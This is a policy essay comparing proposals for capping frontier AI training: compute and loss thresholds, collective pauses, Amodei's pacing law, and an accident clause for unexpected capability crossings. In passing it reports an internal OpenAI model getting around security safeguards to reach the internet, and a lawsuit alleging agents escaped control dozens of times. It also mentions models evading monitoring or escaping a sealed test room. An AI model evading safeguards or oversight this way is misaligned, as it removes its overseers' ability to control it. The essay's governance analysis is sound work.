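*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the European Union's threshold. Further training of an existing model, including any built before the treaty, would be capped at 10^23 operations. Countries would have to declare any run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations and hand over the training code before it started. Inspectors could ask for checkpoints during the run, and the coalition's technical body could order a pause if it saw worrying abilities.

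A developer would rarely pass the 10^24 limit by accident, because it can calculate the number of operations beforehand. It also couldn't lower its count by switching to a different number format, since the draft uses whichever counting method gives the higher figure. The lower limits are easier to pass unintentionally. For a model with 400 billion parameters, 10^23 operations of further training cover only about 42 billion tokens, and a long stage of reinforcement learning could exceed that without anyone planning it.

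Small groups could also cross a threshold by accident. The draft allows anyone to own, without monitoring, a cluster as powerful as 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half its top speed, such a cluster would take four years to reach 10^24 operations but only about 15 days to reach 10^22, the limit for undeclared training runs. A university laboratory that left a run going for a month would do about twice as much computing as that limit allows.

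The head of the technical body can also change the limits immediately if waiting would be dangerous, and the change lasts 30 days unless the coalition's council extends it. A run could therefore be legal when it starts and over the limit a week later. The developer would not be at fault if it stopped as soon as it heard of the change.

The draft makes little allowance for such distinctions. If a run is unauthorised and breaks the training limits, the other parties "shall" assume that its aim is superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors therefore do not have to prove intent, but the rule treats the university laboratory like a secret military project, at least at first.

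Under the draft, a government that discovers a run over the limit on its territory must stop and report it, and the run may restart only with the technical body's approval. This gives an honest government a way to deal with a careless company. But reporting the run means admitting to something the draft presumes is hostile. Enforcement begins with diplomacy and sanctions and can escalate to disrupting the project, although the parties also promise to use a dispute process to avoid unnecessary action. Governments would be more willing to report a run if the presumption did not apply when they reported it before anyone else had detected it.

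### Pausing together after a failed test

Alaga and Schuett propose testing models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails the tests, its developer would pause some work and tell the other developers, who would also pause related work. They would resume once they had studied the ability and put precautions in place. The scheme could rest on public pressure, an agreement among the developers, a shared auditor, or a law.

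The main objection to stopping alone is that rivals carry on. In a collective pause they stop too, so a developer that reports a crossing doesn't lose ground. However, the other companies then have to stop for a crossing they did not cause. Suppose five developers each do four large runs a year, and each run has a 5 per cent chance of crossing a threshold. The industry would have about one crossing for every year of work. If each led to a three-month pause, all five companies would spend about a fifth of their time stopped.

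Having to pause would give the other companies a reason to dispute the test result. It could also tempt a company that had fallen behind to declare a crossing on weak evidence, because the pause would hold back the leaders. A shared auditor would reduce both problems. Alaga and Schuett recognised that an agreement among competitors to stop work might break antitrust law, which is a good reason to prefer a legal duty to pause.

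So far, companies have paused separately, as OpenAI did with some of its work on Astra. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI also delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards to reach the internet. Anthropic announced its own delay in November. Nothing required other developers to stop too.

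### A shared limit on loss

Pachocki argues for a shared measure partly because companies cannot coordinate without one. Under his proposal, developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. "We must establish a stopping point," he told MIT Technology Review, according to The Rupture Brief.

A developer could usually avoid passing a loss limit by accident, because it can measure the loss at every checkpoint and stop when it gets close. It might still overshoot slightly, since developers often make smaller adjustments to the model near the end of a run, which lowers the loss faster. A loss limit also accounts for improvements in pre-training methods that a compute limit would miss. For this reason, Tenobrus of METR, quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase, considers loss a much better basis for a limit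 than compute.

Kaplan objects that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning and that a developer can influence the figure. He also expects a limit on pre-training to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". If he is right, the industry could become less safe even if every developer respected the limit. According to oaoage, Kaplan would track overall ability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research together.

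Lorica is also concerned that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train. Larsen and colleagues call the result an "overhang" of methods that companies have discovered but not yet used. Someone could steal them, and a company that broke the agreement could use them to catch up very quickly. An overhang would also make accidents more likely. The first large run after a long wait would combine many methods that nobody had tried together at full scale, so the developer's forecast would be less reliable than usual.

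A dispute over whether a developer had passed the limit could be hard to settle, because a company might raise its measured loss for good reasons, such as training its model to predict several tokens at once or changing how it divides text into tokens. Larsen and colleagues think that an outside body could build a common test set, and that auditors could read the training code and try to recover abilities a company had hidden. They support the proposal despite its gaps, but point out that Pachocki did not name an adjudicator. Without one, a developer would decide for itself whether it had crossed the limit.

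In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. Downes (2026), in a short commentary of the same title, dismissed this proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. The criticism is about right if each company judges its own safeguards, but too harsh if an independent body judges them.

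### Amodei's law and Anthropic's delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, but thinks developers must slow down enough to get through the most dangerous period safely. He wants legislation that includes risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the most advanced development.

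*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the main terms. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents. Following a defined procedure, the government could block a release, training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. A significantly more capable model could not help improve future models for an initial 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend this period substantially.

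The waiting period handles surprises unusually well because it starts only when the model exists, so a developer can comply without having forecast anything. A capability threshold requires the developer to have safeguards ready in time, which is difficult if nobody expected the crossing. The waiting period also gives testers time to find abilities that the first tests missed. However, someone still has to decide whether the new model is "significantly" better, and the wait does not stop the developer from using the model for other work or a thief from taking it.

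Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei would keep liability based on fault. Companies would have to pay for harm when they failed to take reasonable care, and obeying the new law would not protect them from lawsuits. A careful company whose model caused harm after an unforeseeable crossing might therefore owe its victims nothing. Mowshowitz supports keeping liability but thinks companies' incentives are too weak for it to work alone.

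Anthropic voluntarily delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the protection of its weights. It also promised that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research on making future models more capable. In a statement reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei calls the six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

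Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay. Under the same model, keeping up the 14-day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and a wait of 60 to 90 days for every improvement would postpone it by about two months. These estimates are medians of very wide ranges, and they measure speed, whereas Anthropic delayed the run mainly to improve security. The delay could be worthwhile even if it slowed progress by only a day, provided it made the weights much harder to steal.

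Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait absurdly short. If six more generations of Claude were enough to reach a decisive level of ability, as he assumes for the sake of argument, the waits would add up to 84 days. His criticism is fair if the wait is meant to give society time to adapt. For catching an unexpected ability before the model helps build its successor, two weeks is long enough for most automated tests but too short for realistic attack exercises or laboratory trials.

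The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a longer wait, with companies using only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier for AI research. Lifland also disagrees with Amodei about capability thresholds and would rather limit how much computing power companies use for AI research. He expects disputes over whether a given model is too dangerous, because the science of risk assessment is weak, but still thinks the government should have the power to block one.

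### Compute limits miss better methods

Honest developers seldom pass a compute limit by accident, but the limit does not fix what a model can do. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given ability falls threefold each year. Three years after their treaty took effect, a legal run of 10^24 operations could produce a model that would have taken 27 times as much computing at the start:

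3^3 × 10^24 = 2.7 × 10^25 operations

To keep abilities constant, the coalition would have to lower the limit to about 3.7 × 10^22 by then. Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same estimate, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, alone reduced the necessary computing about 7.2-fold. The draft therefore also bans some AI research and lets larger runs use only techniques on an approved list. Those rules make surprises less likely, but they are much more intrusive than counting operations, and a researcher can break one just by thinking of a better method.

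A capability limit covers a dangerous model however the developer made it, but even careful developers will sometimes cross the limit unexpectedly. Abilities that matter to AI research are also getting harder to measure, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

The AI Futures Project suggests setting a capability cap on a broad measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, with private tests that companies cannot train for. A developer can forecast a broad average better than a single skill, so such a cap would probably lead to fewer accidental crossings. However, it would miss a model that was ordinary overall but exceptionally good at hacking.

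An agreement can use both kinds of limit, with runs selected for monitoring based on compute and models selected for protection based on capability tests. MIRI's draft does this to some extent, since its inspectors can pause a legal run that produces worrying results. Under a combined system, developers would rarely breach the compute limit by accident, and the difficult cases would be legal runs that produced a model more capable than anyone expected.

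### One run under two proposals

Suppose an American company declares a training run of 8 × 10^23 operations and uses only approved techniques. Together, the techniques work far better than anyone expected. They have the same effect as 7.2 times the computing, so the model is as capable as one that would previously have taken about 5.8 × 10^24 operations. Tests show that it can break into well-protected systems without human help, an ability that officials had agreed no model should have without special safeguards.

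Under MIRI's draft, no one has to assume that the company was aiming at superintelligence, because it had permission and stayed below the compute limit. The technical body can order the company to pause, and it can immediately lower the limit to keep other developers from repeating the run. The US and Chinese governments can both learn of the problem through the coalition.

After 30 days, the lower limit needs the approval of a council in which the United States and China each have a veto. China might refuse because its own developers would want to match the American result. A pause order would stop the run, but the company would still have a working model. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their framework concentrates on preventing dangerous training and that controlling the use of a finished model would take more invasive measures.

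Amodei's law would give the government more control over that model. The company would have assessed the risks at the start, and evaluators working inside the company would probably see the test results soon after its staff did. The government could block both internal use and release until the safeguards were good enough. The company would also have to wait at least 60 days before using the model to improve others. If it followed these rules, crossing the threshold would not breach the law.

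But under a domestic law, China would have no right to know about the crossing. If it heard a rumour that an American company had a powerful new hacking system, it would have no inspectors to find out whether the company had planned to build one. It might assume the worst, even if the law handled the accident well. An international agreement therefore needs both the notice that MIRI's draft provides and the control Amodei proposes over how the company uses the model.

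### What inspectors can learn about intent

Inspectors first have to establish that a developer crossed the limit, which may be hard. Suppose records show that a company ran 1,000 H100 chips for 30 days. At full speed, the chips would do about 2.6 × 10^24 operations, but real training uses only part of a chip's capacity, so the actual total would be lower.

| Share of capacity used | Operations in 30 days | Position under a limit of 10^24 |
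|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7.7 × 10^23 | Legal |
| 40% | 1.03 × 10^24 | Just over |
| 50% | 1.28 × 10^24 | Clearly over |

An inspector could not tell an honest run from a breach by counting only chips and hours. Detailed training logs would establish how much compute the run used, and the declared code would show whether the company had changed its plan. An unexplained change during the run would be evidence that the company intended the breach, though it may only have been fixing a fault.

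Such records show what happened and in what order, but they don't show why as well. A manager can cancel a test in a conversation that nobody records. MIRI's draft would add interviews and protection for whistleblowers, which is practical because, by Scher and colleagues' estimate, only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to this research. Amodei wants every leading company to admit evaluators with roughly the same access as employees. These evaluators could hear about a decision while people were still arguing over it. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators.

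Anthropic's delay shows how hard it is to judge a company's motive from outside. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished one round of pre-training and would have spent those weeks on later training anyway. Monitoring the chips would show which kind of training Anthropic ran, but not what it would have done without the announcement. Another reader replied that someone would blow the whistle on a fake pause. Evaluators could judge motive better by comparing the announcement with plans the company wrote beforehand.

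Courts can establish what a company knew better than most inspectors can, because they can demand internal documents and question staff under oath. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that it had knowingly tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and had lost control of its agents at least 80 times, according to The Rupture Brief. The case may reveal much more about what OpenAI knew than any technical record could. But court cases take years, and no court could compel a foreign government to produce its files in the same way.

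Inspectors may never learn whether a company acted alone or on its government's orders. An agreement between states can avoid depending on the answer by judging what the government does once it knows about the run. If the government fails to stop the run, it is responsible for the continued training, even if it had nothing to do with the start.

### Designing an accident clause

An accident clause should require the developer to make the model safe before the parties discuss blame. The developer would stop using the model, restrict access to the weights and send a first notice within 72 hours of seriously suspecting a crossing, the deadline New York already sets for reporting incidents. Full test results could follow within two weeks. A single deadline would either delay the first warning or encourage the developer to send results its testers had not checked.

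Consultation should begin privately, because a government can correct a mistake more easily before its rival accuses it in public. The United States and China may soon have a suitable channel, as the White House has taken steps, which Amodei welcomes, towards a hotline between them for reporting AI incidents. Talks about a model need a time limit of perhaps 30 days, whereas talks about a test explosion could last for months, and the model's weights should stay sealed throughout. If the parties still disagreed, a technical panel chosen in advance would decide whether the model had crossed the threshold and what safeguards it needed.

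The parties to an agreement would also have to decide who holds the weights. A rival government will not trust the developer to keep its own model sealed, and the developer's government will not hand the model to a rival. The parties could encrypt the weights and divide the key among the developer, its government and the inspectors, so that all three would have to agree before anyone could use the model. Testing could then take place in a secure room with all three present.

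Some governments might insist on deleting the model, which is simpler than sealing it and removes the temptation to use it in a crisis. But inspectors who watch a company delete or seal a file still can't prove that no other copy exists. A reasonable compromise would be to seal the weights for up to 90 days while testers study why the model unexpectedly crossed the threshold, then delete them unless the developer has put adequate safeguards in place. Immediate deletion would be safer for a model that might escape even from a sealed test room.

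The developer should not keep any advantage it gained before reporting the crossing. If it used the model in research for 30 days and that research went 50 per cent faster, it gained about 15 days of work, so halting the research for 15 days would cancel the advantage. Inspectors will need to know how the model improved so they can adjust the limits, but telling every party would help all of them cross the same threshold. The technical body should therefore keep the details confidential and tell the other parties only how large the gain was.

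Repeated accidents call for closer supervision, but the right number to tolerate depends on how often honest developers have them. If a developer does eight large runs in two years, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of a crossing, these are the chances of repeated accidents:

| Crossings in two years | Chance for one honest developer | Chance that at least one of five honest developers has this many |
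|---|---|---|
| Two or more | 6% | 26% |
| Three or more | 0.6% | 3% |

Treating a second crossing as proof of cheating would quite often condemn an honest developer. It would be better to require the developer to get outside approval for each later run and to keep a wider safety margin. After a third crossing, the developer should have to show that it was not at fault. The number of crossings that triggers each response would need to change if developers did many more runs or if their forecasts proved unreliable.

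### Whether to be lenient

Inspectors will probably depend on developers to report most unexpected abilities, and this is the best argument for leniency. Suppose developers report 20 per cent of crossings under a harsh rule and 80 per cent under a lenient one, and inspectors find 30 per cent of the rest. Then 56 per cent of crossings stay hidden under the harsh rule and 14 per cent under the lenient one. With these invented figures, leniency would leave fewer hidden crossings unless it made crossings at least four times as common.

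Leniency also protects the agreement. A government that expects sanctions for an honest report has a reason to hide its company's mistake, and hiding it would turn a technical failure into real cheating. A rival that later discovered the secret would find it hard to believe the crossing was an accident.

The case against leniency is that the first crossing may do irreversible harm. Scher and colleagues compare anyone creating even one superintelligence to a mass thermonuclear exchange, and they want a treaty strong enough to prevent it even by accident. If they are right about the danger, a prompt and honest report would come too late. Leniency could also encourage developers to plan runs just below the limit, as the United States did with its nuclear tests, because they would expect to be excused for going over.

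This objection is persuasive for a limit set at the point of catastrophe, but much weaker for one set well below it. MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations is less than the computing used to train several models that were already public in 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1, so a run that went slightly over would be unlikely to cause a disaster by itself. The closer a limit is to the real danger, the less lenient an agreement can safely be, so governments that reject a wide safety margin should expect to need much harsher rules.
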